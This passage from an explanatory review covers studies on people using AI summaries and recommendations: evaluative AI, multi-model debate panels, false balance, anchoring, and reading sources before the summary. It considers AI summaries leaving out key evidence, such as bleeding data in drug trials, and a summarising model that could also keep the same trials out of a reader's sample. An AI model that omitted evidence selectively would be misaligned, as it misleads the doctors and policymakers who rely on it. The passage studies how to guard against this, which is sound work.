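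*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the chance that each person's income was above the median, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. They worked alone, with a recommendation, with evidence for and against, with both the recommendation and the evidence, or with two buttons that revealed the evidence for and the evidence against. The buttons did not significantly improve performance, and participants engaged little with the evidence the buttons revealed. Le and colleagues had displayed evidence by default, which may partly explain the different results.

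Neither experiment tested how a system selects evidence. The participants could see all the characteristics of the house or person, so the system could only help them weigh information they already had. In a summary of forty trial reports, one model would choose the evidence for both columns and could leave the bleeding out of each. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning deliberate together, but this is a research agenda and has not yet been tested as a remedy.

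### Shared omissions, false balance and unread cases

Using several models, as the National Intelligence University researcher advised, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two models each leave bleeding out of 40 per cent of their summaries, and their omissions are independent, both will leave it out 16 per cent of the time. If they learned the same habit and always omit it together, the figure stays at 40 per cent. Instructing one model to argue against the drug should break some shared habits, but it can't recover a report that the search program never supplied to either model.

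The best available evidence on mixing models is about how accurately AI judges decide, not about what summaries leave out. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then deliberate. When the panels contained different models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. When every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. In the single-model panels, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer about twice as often as judges in a wrong minority. In the mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority switched more often. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so mixing models may not explain the whole difference.

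False balance is a drawback of debate even where debate helps overall. In Rahman and colleagues' study, between 12 and 20 per cent of initially correct answers became wrong after a debate, depending on how confident the person had been. With a single consultant, 27 to 41 per cent did. Neither group received a fair summary, which is the comparison that matters for a settled question. If thirty-six of forty trials found that a drug had a clear benefit, a full-length case against it could persuade some doctors who had been right.

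Busy readers may open only one of two summaries. If they open both, the order effect that Wang and colleagues found suggests that the first could have more influence. Putting both cases on one page and varying which comes first would keep either from having a consistent advantage. Readers could also hand both cases to a third model, but this is a poor substitute for reading them. When Carro and colleagues tested models without planting any beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, and most of the other models did not clearly improve. Newer models might do better.

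### Judging before opening the summary

Changing the reading order takes much less work than producing a rival summary. A decision-maker can write down a first judgment, or read a few of the sources, before opening the AI summary.

Le and colleagues review experiments that compare showing people an AI's recommendation before and after they make a provisional decision. People who decided first relied less on wrong advice, and several studies found more anchoring when the advice came first. One study found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it even when the AI was more accurate, so deciding first can reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad.

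Writing down an answer first is not strong protection by itself. All of Rahman and colleagues' participants did so, yet when a consultant argued against a correct first answer, only 49 per cent still gave it at the end. Because everyone wrote an answer first, the study can't show whether even more would have changed their minds otherwise. A first judgment also needs to be based on evidence. A radiologist can look at the X-ray, but a policymaker who has read none of the reports can record only a prior opinion.

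Reading some sources first provides that basis. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, negative AI summaries moved people less than half as far when they had already read four reviews. Reading a sample of the sources can also reveal what a summary omitted. The alarming summary of the possible attack left out four reassuring reports, and a random sample of three of the ten reports would include at least one of those four 83 per cent of the time.

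Rare evidence is easier to miss. If only three of the forty drug trials measured bleeding, a committee member who spends about half an hour reading four reports at random has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. The member or a simple program should pick the reports at random, because the model that wrote the summary could leave the same trials out of the sample.
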